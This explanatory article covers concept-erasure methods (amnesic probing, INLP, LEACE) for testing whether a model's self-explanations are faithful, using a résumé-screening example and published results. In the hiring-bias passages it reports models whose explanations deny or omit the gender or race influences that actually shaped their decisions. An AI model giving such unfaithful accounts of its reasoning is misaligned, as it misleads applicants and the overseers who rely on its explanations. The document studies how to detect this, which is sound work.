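# Incomplete concept erasure and hidden proxies in tests of explanation faithfulness

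## How erasing a concept is used to check an explanation

Concept erasure removes information about a chosen property from a neural network's internal activations. The property might be a person's gender, a word's part of speech or a review's sentiment. Researchers first developed the technique to make models less biased, and later used it to test explanations. If an explanation attributes a model's output to some property, or rules that property out, a tester can erase the property, run the model again and see whether the output changes. The test can give the wrong answer if the erasure leaves behind information that the model can still use, or destroys information unrelated to the property.

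### A résumé screener and its explanation

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen résumés. For each applicant, the model outputs "interview" or "reject", followed by a few sentences of explanation. One explanation reads, "The decision rests on experience and skills. Gender played no part." The employer wants to know whether the claim about gender is true.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and added realistic details about the employer. Interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female applicants. Yet when they searched the written reasoning of three commercial models that showed such gaps, they found no mention of race or gender. The direction of the bias also varies between models. *Can LLMs Hire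 Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 13 models on gender and 14 on race, documents a reversal across model generations.

An older example shows the same gap between answer and explanation in a single question. Asked to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, GPT-3.5 favoured the woman 74% to 26%. With the genders swapped and everything else the same, it favoured the older candidate, now a woman, 70% to 30%. None of its explanations across 100 trials credited gender. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, use this case to define a "hidden concept" as one that affects the answer but gets no credit in the explanation. They call an explanation incomplete if it omits such a concept, and unsound if it credits a concept that had no influence.

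Both faults are failures of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard account of the difference in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They warn that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

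Checking whether people make better decisions with explanations also doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Large language models make the problem worse because they write fluent prose about themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes such self-explanations as highly plausible but of questionable faithfulness.

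Jacovi and Goldberg also propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful, because any explanation simplifies the model and so must diverge from it somewhere. Even a graded measure requires some way of intervening on the model.

### From deleting words to deleting information

The simplest intervention is to delete part of the input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations that consist of highlighted snippets of text, turned this idea into a score. Let $x_i$ be an input, $r_i$ the snippets that the explanation picks out, and $m(x_i)_j$ the probability that model $m$ assigns to its original prediction $j$. Then

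$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x_i)_j - m(x_i \setminus r_i)_j$$

where $x_i \setminus r_i$ is the input without the snippets. If the screener gives a résumé an 80% chance of "interview", and 35% once the line about managing a team of twelve has gone, that line scores 0.45. A high score suggests that the snippet influenced the prediction and a low score suggests that it did not. A negative score means that the model grew more confident without its supposed reasons. A companion score, sufficiency, subtracts the probability that the model assigns when it sees the snippets alone.

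The scores can separate faithful explanations from plausible ones. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared highlights from attention weights (numbers inside the model that govern how strongly it draws on each word) with highlights from LIME, a method that perturbs the input and measures how the output changes. The attention highlights matched human annotators' highlights better, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking quality. But LIME's highlights scored higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129.

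If the screener's denial is true and gender played no part, deleting every sign of gender should instead leave the probability of an interview unchanged. Jacovi and Goldberg trace tests of this kind to what they call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently of the rest. They report the assumption as common practice but do not endorse it.

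Deletion has weaknesses even where the relevant words are easy to find. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe two sentences that differ only in their last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other. The model classifies the first as positive and the second as negative, and the explanation correctly picks out the last word each time. Deleting that word makes the sentences identical, so the model must give both the same label, and one of the two correct explanations fails the test. A text with words missing may also look unlike anything in the model's training data, which alone may change the output. Herrewijnen and colleagues collect further complications with large language models, which may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed, and whose predictions can change when a comma is removed.

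A concept is a property of the input that people can name, treated as a variable C with labelled values. Erasing a concept such as gender is difficult because no fixed list of words expresses it. A résumé may indicate gender through a first name, a pronoun, a sports team or a scholarship. Karvonen and Marks studied a similar problem for race. They added a line about membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés, and the models they tested favoured applicants with ties to historically Black colleges. Luo and colleagues use a second language model to delete concepts. It lists the concepts in a question and removes those that the first explanation did not name as influences on the answer. The original model then answers the shortened question. Their guarantee holds only if the second model has identified the concepts correctly.

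Erasing the concept inside the model could spare a tester from having to find every word that hints at it. As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and this vector of activations, h, is called the representation. It may combine scattered hints about an applicant's gender in a form that the tester can locate and remove all at once.

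To locate the concept, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from the representation. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe can also use interactions between them. If a probe can use h to tell male from female applicants, the model encodes gender. The model may still not use gender, because later layers may not depend on that part of the vector. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of information left over from earlier processing. They also note that a probe may succeed by detecting something correlated with the concept, as word frequency is with part of speech. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, distinguishes four properties that researchers tend to conflate: a variable can be present in a model, attributable to certain components,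 open to perturbation, and causally used. None of the first three establishes the fourth.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced amnesic probing, which turned probes into a test of whether a model uses the information they find. The paper's experiments were on the language model BERT. For the résumé screener, the method would work as follows.

The tester collects representations of many résumés, labels each with the applicant's gender, and trains a linear probe on them. If the probe does no better than chance, the test ends there, because Elazar and colleagues take a concept that no probe can find to be unavailable to the model as well. If the probe succeeds, its weights form a vector w, a direction in the space of activations along which male and female applicants differ. The tester then subtracts from each representation the part that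 lies along w:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For example, if there are two activations, with h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), the dot product of h and w is 4 and the squared length of w is 2. The tester therefore subtracts (4/2) × (1, 1) from h and gets (1, −1), whose dot product with w is zero. Doing the same for every other résumé also makes its dot product with w zero, so the probe gives them all the same score.

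A second probe trained on the altered vectors may still find gender along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a probe and subtracts the direction it finds. They stopped when a new probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. The tester then feeds the altered representation back into the rest of the model and measures how much the output changes.

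Altering a representation in any way could change the model's output, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. In the first, they removed the same number of directions at random. If this hurt performance as much as removing the property's directions did, they concluded that there was no evidence that the model used the property. In the second, they attached the property's correct value to each altered representation and retrained the later layers. If performance recovered, the loss of the property was enough to explain the original drop. They acknowledged that recovery does not prove that the erasure removed only the property, because the model might use the restored labels to compensate for other losses.

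BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that is small by present standards, was trained to predict words from their context. Elazar and colleagues tested which grammatical properties it relies on for this by erasing six properties, one at a time, from the representation just before the final word-prediction step. In the version of the experiment described below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any erasure was about 94%.

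| Property | Probe accuracy (constant guess) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
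| Phrase start | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase end | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency, part of speech and named entities matter for word prediction, but that phrase boundaries, at this point in the model, do not. A probe could read phrase boundaries with more than 80% accuracy, yet erasing them did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, they found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure, which is evidence against treating a successful probe as proof that the model uses a property.

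Coarse part of speech is the clearest positive case. Erasing it cut BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

The dependency result is much weaker. The erasure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representation, leaving so little that removing random directions instead did almost as much harm. In the hidden-word version, accuracy was 4.67% after either removal.

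Five years later, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the six experiments. With INLP, random removal lowered accuracy more than targeted removal for two properties, dependency and fine part of speech, so by the original rule neither result counted as evidence of use. The paper then tested two erasers that remove only one direction per class, mean projection and LEACE, which has a mathematical guarantee. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94%, and targeted removal still lowered it for all three properties. This supported the original conclusion that BERT uses them, but the effect was smaller. Erasing fine part of speech had lowered accuracy by 82 points in the original study, compared with 29 with mean projection and 23 with LEACE, so most of the original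 drop probably came from damage to other information.

Researchers still use this basic design to test explanations themselves. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) ablates the internal features that a model's prediction shares with its written reasoning, and compares the change in answer probability with the change from ablating random features. *NeuroFaith* (2025) uses a related score based on how important the concepts in a self-explanation are inside the model.

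### The argument behind a verdict

Every such test, on BERT or on the résumé screener, relies on the same argument about a concept C:

1. The erasure removed all information about C at the chosen site, meaning the layer and token positions where the tester intervened.
2. The erasure removed nothing else.
3. The model could not obtain C by another route.
4. The model's behaviour changed, or it did not.

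Therefore C mattered to the behaviour, or it did not.

Premise 1 requires the erasure to be complete, and premise 2 requires it to be selective. Elazar and colleagues described both as ideals and doubted that anyone could fully meet them, since a network may store a concept such as part of speech in a form entangled with other properties of the text. Erasure therefore relies on the linearity assumption again, this time inside the model, because it assumes that one concept's contribution can be separated cleanly from the rest.

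Suppose first that the screener's decisions stay the same after gender is erased. The tester reaches a null verdict, that gender did not matter, and the explanation "Gender played no part" passes the test. This verdict rests on premises 1 and 3. If some information about gender survived at the site or reached the output from elsewhere, the decisions could have stayed the same because the model was still using it. A breach of premise 2 is less of a threat here, because collateral damage tends to change behaviour. It could produce a false null verdict only if it happened to cancel the effect of losing gender.

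The BERT experiments give reason to doubt both premises. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, new probes trained on the layers above scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. Later layers had rebuilt most of the erased information, presumably from information that linear erasure does not remove, such as the word's identity. Erasing just before the output leaves little room for rebuilding, but a null result then applies only to that last step. Erasing phrase boundaries at that point made no difference, but in the hidden-word version, erasing them from middle layers lowered accuracy somewhat.

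For these reasons, Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged performance does not show that the information was unused. Eftekharizadeh likewise holds that a failed test permits only the conclusion that the tested pathway is "not established."

If the decisions do change, the tester concludes that gender mattered and that the screener's denial was false. Any gender information that survives the erasure does not undermine this conclusion, because it can only make the erasure's effect smaller. But the conclusion does depend on premise 2. If the erasure also removed years of experience or broke the model, the decisions would change whether or not gender had ever affected them. Karvonen and Marks found that setting the race and gender directions to zero made some Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers. A gentler edit, which moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups, kept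 the models working and brought the gaps in interview rates below 2.5%.

Comparing with random directions guards against only part of this danger. Eftekharizadeh used prompts containing a cue that named a wrong answer, and fitted a direction in the model's activations that tracked which answer the cue named. In the strongest case, intervening on that direction had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction of matched geometry, which would normally count as success. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the cue, reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

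Premise 4 depends on what the tester measures. A screener that outputs only "interview" or "reject" will show no change if the probability of an interview falls from 80% to 60%. An average over all applicants can also hide a large effect on a few, as BERT's average hid the difference between determiners and nouns.

Many of the threats to a null verdict are hidden proxies. A hidden proxy is anything left after erasure that carries information about the concept and that the model can use. It may be a linear copy of the concept that a linear probe can still read, either along a direction the erasure missed or at another layer or token position. It may be a nonlinear trace, where no weighted sum of activations reveals the concept but some nonlinear combination does, such as whether two activations have the same sign. Or it may be a correlated feature, a different property such as a career break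 or field of study that predicts the applicant's gender better than chance.

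## What linear erasure guarantees

Premise 1 requires an erasure to remove all information about the concept at the chosen site. Linear erasers are designed to meet a weaker condition, linear guardedness, which rules out linear copies of the concept but not other hidden proxies. The simplest form of the test deletes a single probe direction, which usually doesn't meet even this weaker condition.

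### What linear guardedness means

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term along with INLP, calling representations linearly guarded for a concept if no linear classifier can predict the concept from them more accurately than by always guessing its most common value. *LEACE* (2023) restates the condition in terms of loss, a measure of prediction error that training reduces. It defines h as linearly guarded for C if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss. A constant predictor ignores h and makes the same prediction for every input. If 40% of applicants are women, for example, it gives every résumé a 40% chance of coming from a woman. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the standard choice for training classifiers.

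The switch to loss makes an exact result possible: h is linearly guarded if and only if its mean is the same for every value of the concept. Take a concept with two values, coded 0 and 1. Let p be the share of examples with C = 1, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean representations of the two groups. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, C) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

so equal means and zero covariance are the same condition.

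The first half of the proof shows that when the group means are equal, a linear predictor does no better than a constant one. Suppose the predictor outputs b + wᵀh. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average output (Jensen's inequality). The average output is b + wᵀμ₁ for women and b + wᵀμ₀ for men. If the means are equal, so are these outputs, and the predictor does no better than a constant that gives everyone that output.

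The second half shows that unequal means always give a linear predictor an advantage. Start from the best constant, which assigns everyone the probability p, and consider adding a small weight vector w. Under cross-entropy, the gradient of the expected loss at w = 0 is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - C)\,h] = -\mathrm{Cov}(h, C)$$

If the covariance is not zero, a small step in its direction lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant.

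Some linear rules can still sort people by gender when the two groups have equal means. Suppose that after an erasure, some weighted sum of the activations equals 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four women, and −1, −1, −1 and 3 for four men. Both groups average zero, so a probe trained on this sum with cross-entropy gives everyone the same probability. But a screener that selects everyone with a positive score for interview will select three of the women and one of the men. Linear guardedness equalises the groups' average scores, but not necessarily the share of each group above a cut-off.

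The theorem also gives a simple test for any eraser that multiplies h by a matrix A and adds a constant. The covariance after erasure is A times the covariance before, so the eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when A maps the difference in means, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, to zero. An eraser therefore needs to remove only one direction for a concept with two values, and at most K − 1 directions for a concept with K values.

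### From one probe direction to LEACE

Single-direction ablation subtracts the part of h along the probe's weight vector w. It passes the test only if w is parallel to δ, and a trained probe's weights usually are not. A least-squares probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of h, which describes how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. The probe uses these correlations to cancel noise, so it can put weight on an activation that carries no information about the concept on its own.

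Four résumés, adapted from an example in *LEACE*, illustrate this. The first activation is 1 if the applicant has a degree and −1 otherwise. The second is the sum of the first activation and the applicant's gender, coded 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The women's representations are (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the men's are (1, 0) and (−1, −2). Subtracting the first activation from the second gives gender exactly, so the best probe has w = (−1, 1). The group means are (0, 1) for women and (0, −1) for men, which differ only in the second activation. After the tester deletes w, the women's representations are (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the men's are (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). The means still differ, so a new linear probe can still beat a constant.

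INLP would then delete that probe's direction too. Each direction it finds is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues first tried it on GloVe, a set of vectors that represent English words, using words that leaned towards "he" or "she". A linear classifier told the two groups apart perfectly before the erasure and with 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. Ten rounds lowered accuracy to 54.4%, whereas deleting ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. They concluded that gender is spread over dozens to hundreds of directions.

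Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, revised that conclusion. Their method, RLACE, treats erasure as a game between a probe and an eraser:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{A \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_{n} \ell\big(C_n,\ g(\theta^{\top} A h_n)\big)$$

Here A is a projection that removes k directions, θ is the probe's weight vector, g converts the probe's score into a prediction, and ℓ is the loss. An optimiser adjusts θ to lower the total loss and A to raise it. INLP optimises only θ, then removes the direction of θ.

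For linear regression, removing the covariance between h and C solves the game exactly. INLP starts by removing the direction of the best regressor instead, so it generally removes more directions than necessary. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues had no such formula for classification. The projections do not form a convex set, so RLACE searches over their weighted averages, alternating between small improvements to the probe and to the eraser.

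"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" compared two erasure methods, INLP and RLACE, on BERT's representations of short biographies, from which a linear classifier could predict gender with 99.3% accuracy. Removing one INLP direction left gender accuracy at 99.0%, because a classifier could still read gender along other directions. Removing one RLACE direction cut it to 52.5%, about the same as always guessing the more common gender (53.5%). Removing 100 INLP directions lowered gender accuracy to 53.2%, but it also lowered accuracy at predicting the person's profession from 79.1% to 71.9%. With the single RLACE direction removed, profession accuracy was 78.9%.

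An even simpler method, mean projection, removes δ itself. On the word-vector task, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single mean projection guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. *LEACE* later proved that mean projection always achieves linear guardedness for a concept with two values.

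The LEACE method offers the same guarantee with a smaller edit. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write its formula as

$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (h - \mu)$$

where μ is the mean of h over all examples and Σ is its covariance matrix. The matrix Σ^{1/2} is the square root of Σ, and Σ^{+1/2} is the pseudoinverse of that square root, which is the ordinary inverse whenever one exists. P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of Σ^{+1/2}Cov(h, C), which for a concept with two values is a single direction.

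The formula's steps run from right to left. LEACE subtracts the mean from h and then "whitens" the result, rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept. Σ^{1/2} undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original h.

For a concept with two values and an invertible Σ, the formula reduces to

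$$r(h) = h - \frac{w^{\top}(h - \mu)}{w^{\top}\delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

LEACE thus measures the concept along the direction of the least-squares probe but subtracts it along the difference in means. In the résumé example, it measures gender as the second activation minus the first, then subtracts the result from the second activation. The representation (1, 2) becomes (1, 1), and the second activation now encodes only the degree. Mean projection would set the second activation to zero and lose that information.

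| Eraser | What (1, 2) becomes | Distance between group means | Mean squared change to h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| One probe direction | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| Mean projection | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

No eraser of the form Ah + b achieves linear guardedness with a smaller mean squared change to h than LEACE, however the tester rescales or weights the activations when measuring the change. If the tester knows the concept's value for every example at the time of the edit, a variant of LEACE can make a smaller edit. But a small change to h could still have a large effect on the model's output, which the theorem does not cover.

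The choice of eraser can alter a test's conclusion about where a model uses a concept. *LEACE* repeats the amnesic probing experiment for coarse part of speech, erasing it from one layer of BERT at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. After INLP, a probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common one. Erasure damaged word prediction most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

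### Refitting the probe

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked whether single-direction ablation removes what it targets. The main experiments used small models with four layers and 128 activations per token. They covered five designs: the Transformer, on which most language models are based; Mamba and Mamba-2, which carry a compressed state forward through the text; and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Jiang trained four copies of each design, from different random starting points, on each of three tasks:

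- **Parity:** say whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even (2 classes).
- **Permutations:** track the combined result of a series of reorderings of three objects (6 classes).
- **Bracket depth:** say how many brackets are currently open, up to ten (11 classes).

These tasks make good test cases because the concept is the correct answer. A model that solves the parity task must compute parity, so a finding that parity does not affect its output must be wrong.

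For each model, Jiang trained a linear probe on a layer, deleted the probe's direction and trained a fresh probe on the altered activations. The fresh probe usually did as well as the original. For the Transformer on bracket depth, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion. For Mamba on parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Across the 60 trained models, 58 of the fresh probes scored within 0.02 of the original. Both exceptions were copies of Mamba trained on parity, and only one of them differed substantially.

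The weight vectors of a probe for K classes span K − 1 directions, known as its row space. Jiang also deleted the whole row space, removing 5 directions for permutations and 10 for bracket depth. Refitted probes still recovered the original accuracy.

Jiang found that deleting the probe's direction reduced the models' own advantage over chance by close to a third on bracket depth, but by only 0 to 4.9% on parity and permutations. Under the usual reading, these results would have misled a tester into concluding that the models rely on bracket depth but not on parity or permutations. An appendix gives much larger drops on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the Transformer, so the near-zero figures may depend on the details of the procedure.

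Jiang then replaced the single deletion with INLP, removing directions until a linear probe fell to chance or the total reached 100, and added the random-direction control from amnesic probing. The results for parity and permutations reversed the earlier verdict:

| Task (chance accuracy) | Model | Directions removed | Accuracy of a fresh probe | Performance lost after INLP | Performance lost after random removal |
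|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (50%) | Transformer | 96 | 65.6% | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| | Mamba | 72 | 51.2% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| | Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| | LSTM | 100 | 85.9% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| | GRU | 100 | 64.6% | 77.9% | 2.4% |
| Permutations (16.7%) | Transformer | 96 | 19.4% | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| | Mamba | 97 | 22.2% | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| | Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4% | 98.1% | 2.1% |
| | LSTM | 100 | 56.1% | 92.5% | 0.0% |
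| | GRU | 100 | 34.9% | 85.3% | 2.8% |

For bracket depth, INLP reached the limit of 100 directions in every model, and removing 100 random directions out of 128 reduced performance by between 31% and 64%. Jiang therefore compared the two after 32 directions instead. At that point, INLP had reduced the Transformer's performance by 83%, compared with 4% for random removal, and that of the two Mamba designs by 56% and 67%, compared with 3% and 1%. The evidence was weaker for LSTM and GRU, where random removal alone reduced performance by 28% and 14%.

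The reversal also appeared in two pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Deleting one direction had reduced performance by at most 3.6% in Pythia and about 0.02% in Mamba. Removing up to 256 of their 768 dimensions with INLP reduced it by 71% and 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random directions. Results varied widely between copies of the same model, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points for Pythia.

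Even the corrected test seldom reached linear guardedness. In 12 of the 15 combinations of small model and task, INLP hit its limit in at least one copy before the probe fell to chance. With the pretrained models, the probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. The clearest case is the LSTM on parity, where a fresh probe could still predict parity with 86% accuracy after INLP had removed 100 directions. The large drops are still good evidence that these models used the removed directions, because removing random directions did so little harm.

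### Why copies survive

Jiang explains the recovery with a two-activation example. Suppose a layer stores a value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first activation. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second activation. If the rest of the model reads the second activation, its behaviour does not change, and a tester wrongly concludes that y played no part.

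If the two copies were identical, a typical probe would put equal weight on both, and deleting its direction would erase both. Copies survive more easily when some are noisier than others. Suppose y is 1 or −1, the first activation is y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second is y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe gives the first activation 100 times as much weight as the second. Deleting its direction removes almost all of the first copy and almost none of the second, so a new probe can still read y from the second with about 84% accuracy. With 25 copies as noisy as the second, a new probe could average them and get nearly every case right.

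Deleting w changes only the component of h along w. The component in the orthogonal complement, the set of directions perpendicular to w, stays the same. The part of δ in the complement also remains, and the group means still differ along it. Each round of INLP removes one more direction from the complement, so INLP can take dozens of rounds when a layer holds many copies.

Deleting δ works faster because δ includes the contribution of every copy. The two group means differ by a single vector, however many activations carry gender, so removing that vector makes the means equal in all of them. Jiang's row-space deletion removed K − 1 directions, the most that linear guardedness ever requires, but it took them from the probe rather than from the differences between class means. On parity, mean projection or LEACE would have needed to remove only one direction, whereas INLP removed between 66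 and 100. Even then, the models might still have solved the task by recovering parity from nonlinear traces.

A probe's direction can also carry little of the activations' variance. Many testers rescale every activation to have the same variance before training a probe, then convert the weights back to the original scale. The conversion increases the weight on activations that barely vary. In the fine-tuned Mamba-130M on the parity task, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one, so deleting it hardly changed the representation. Jiang recommends disregarding a result from deleting a single direction if that direction carries less than three times the variance of a random one.

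Jiang concludes that a single-direction ablation cannot show whether the model needed the concept, whatever the size of the drop. That is too strict for large drops when the goal is to judge an explanation. If the model reads y from the first activation and fails when the tester deletes it, y mattered, even though a copy of it survived.

### Limits of the guarantee

LEACE guarantees linear guardedness only on the data used to fit it. It makes the group means equal in that sample, but they may still differ in new data. He et al. point out that a linear probe trained to its optimum on the same sample, with a loss such as cross-entropy, must therefore give every example the same score, so its accuracy will be at chance. This result confirms that the eraser was computed correctly, but it is not evidence about new résumés or about information in nonlinear form.

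Linear erasure can work much less well on new data than on the sample used to fit it. Suppose a representation has 768 activations, each varying independently within each group with a standard deviation of 1, and the true group means are 2 apart. The best linear probe then identifies gender with 84% accuracy. If the tester estimates δ from 1,000 men and 1,000 women and deletes the estimated direction, the small errors in the 768 coordinates add up, and the true means remain about 1.05 apart. A probe trained on plenty of new data could still reach about 70% accuracy. If the tester estimated δ from 100,000 people in each group, the probe would reach only about 52%.

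More data does not help if the new examples come from a different population. Ravfogel and colleagues assume that the fitting and test data come from the same distribution, and warn that this is hard to achieve in practice. An eraser fitted to engineers' résumés may leave a difference between the mean representations of male and female nurses' résumés. Training a new probe on held-out résumés of the kind the screener will process can reveal such a difference.

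A second limit is that the guarantee covers only linear predictors, while the layers after the erasure are usually nonlinear. *LEACE* states that guardedness would stop a model from using a concept provided the class of predictors is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear predictors come closest to meeting this condition when only a linear layer follows the erasure. Nonlinear classifiers have recovered gender after both INLP and RLACE. In one of Jiang's Mamba models, after INLP had removed 23 directions, a fresh linear probe could read parity with only 51.4% accuracy, against 50% by chance, but the model solved the parity task as well as before.

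The guarantee also applies to only one site. An eraser fitted at one layer may do little at another, because the direction of δ changes as the representation passes through the network. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tracked this direction for 17 concepts in 29 language models and compared it at the start and end of the range of layers where each concept was most distinct. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.285, where 1 would mean no change and 0 a right angle. At that cosine, deleting the earlier direction from the later layer would shrink the distance between the group means by only about 4%. Even ablating directions from the end of the range, where most of the turning was over, reduced the separation between groups by an average of 66.3%.

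Choosing the layer where a probe works best does not solve this problem. In the fine-tuned Mamba-130M, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate (99.0%) at the last layer, but deleting its direction there reduced the model's performance by only 0.7%. The same kind of deletion four layers earlier reduced it by 46.3%. The tester must also apply the eraser to the exact vector the probe was trained on. Jiang notes that a Mamba layer returns two vectors, one of which lags a layer behind the sum that later layers read. The lagging vector differs from that sum by 31% in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at either end, so a tester who fits an eraser to one and applies it to the other has no guarantee.

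## Information that survives in nonlinear form

Suppose one layer of the résumé screener has three activations. The first is the applicant's gender, C, coded 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, with equal numbers of each. The second, a, is how much more experience the applicant has than average, which is independent of gender and symmetric about zero. The third is the product aC, which equals a for women and −a for men:

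$$h = (C,\ a,\ aC)$$

Linear erasure removes only the first activation, because the other two have zero covariance with gender. Experience, a, is independent of gender. The third activation is the product aC, and because C² is always 1, its covariance with C is the average of a, which is zero. Among applicants with above-average experience, the product is positive for women and negative for men. Among the rest the signs are reversed, and the two patterns cancel. The mean representations are therefore (1, 0, 0) for women and (−1, 0, 0) for men, so INLP, mean projection and LEACE all set the first activation to zero and leave the others unchanged.

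A later layer can still recover gender by computing

$$f(h) = |h_2 + h_3| - |h_2 - h_3| = 2|a|C$$

For women, h₂ and h₃ are equal, so f is 2|a|. For men, h₃ is −h₂, so f is −2|a|. A ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), one layer of four ReLU units can compute f.

| Applicant | Before erasure | After erasure | f before and after |
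|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, a = 2 | (1, 2, 2) | (0, 2, 2) | 4 |
| Woman, a = −2 | (1, −2, −2) | (0, −2, −2) | 4 |
| Man, a = 2 | (−1, 2, −2) | (0, 2, −2) | −4 |
| Man, a = −2 | (−1, −2, 2) | (0, −2, 2) | −4 |

If the screener offers an interview whenever f is positive, it interviews women and rejects men. Erasing gender changes neither of the activations that f depends on, so every decision stays the same. A new linear probe can do no better than a constant guess, which confirms linear guardedness. The tester concludes that gender had no effect, and the explanation "Gender played no part" passes, even though gender alone determined every decision.

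The random-direction control from amnesic probing would make this mistaken conclusion look better supported. Deleting the gender direction changes no decisions, but deleting a random direction can change some because it usually overlaps with the second and third activations.

### Equal means, different covariances

Linear guardedness constrains only the average representation of each group. The groups may still differ in how their activations vary together. After the erasure in the example, the second and third activations have these covariance matrices, where σ² is the variance of a:

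$$\Sigma_{\text{women}} = \sigma^2\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{men}} = \sigma^2\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

On a plot of h₃ against h₂, the women lie on a rising diagonal and the men on a falling one, and the two lines cross at the shared mean. The covariance matrix for the whole sample is σ² times the identity, so a tester who does not separate the groups sees only two uncorrelated activations.

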